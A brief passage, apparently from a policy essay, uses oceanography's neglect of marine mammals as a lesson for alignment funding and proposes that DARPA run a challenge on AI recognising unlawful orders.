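Oceanography also shows the risk of assuming that neglected questions can wait. By the time oceanographers needed to know about marine mammals, they had weak ties with the biologists who studied these animals. Alignment is in a better position because companies, foundations and civilian governments already pay for most of it and can fund what DARPA leaves out. DARPA could also help at little extra cost by running a challenge on recognising unlawful orders with the universities, models and testing methods that AI Forge already brings together.
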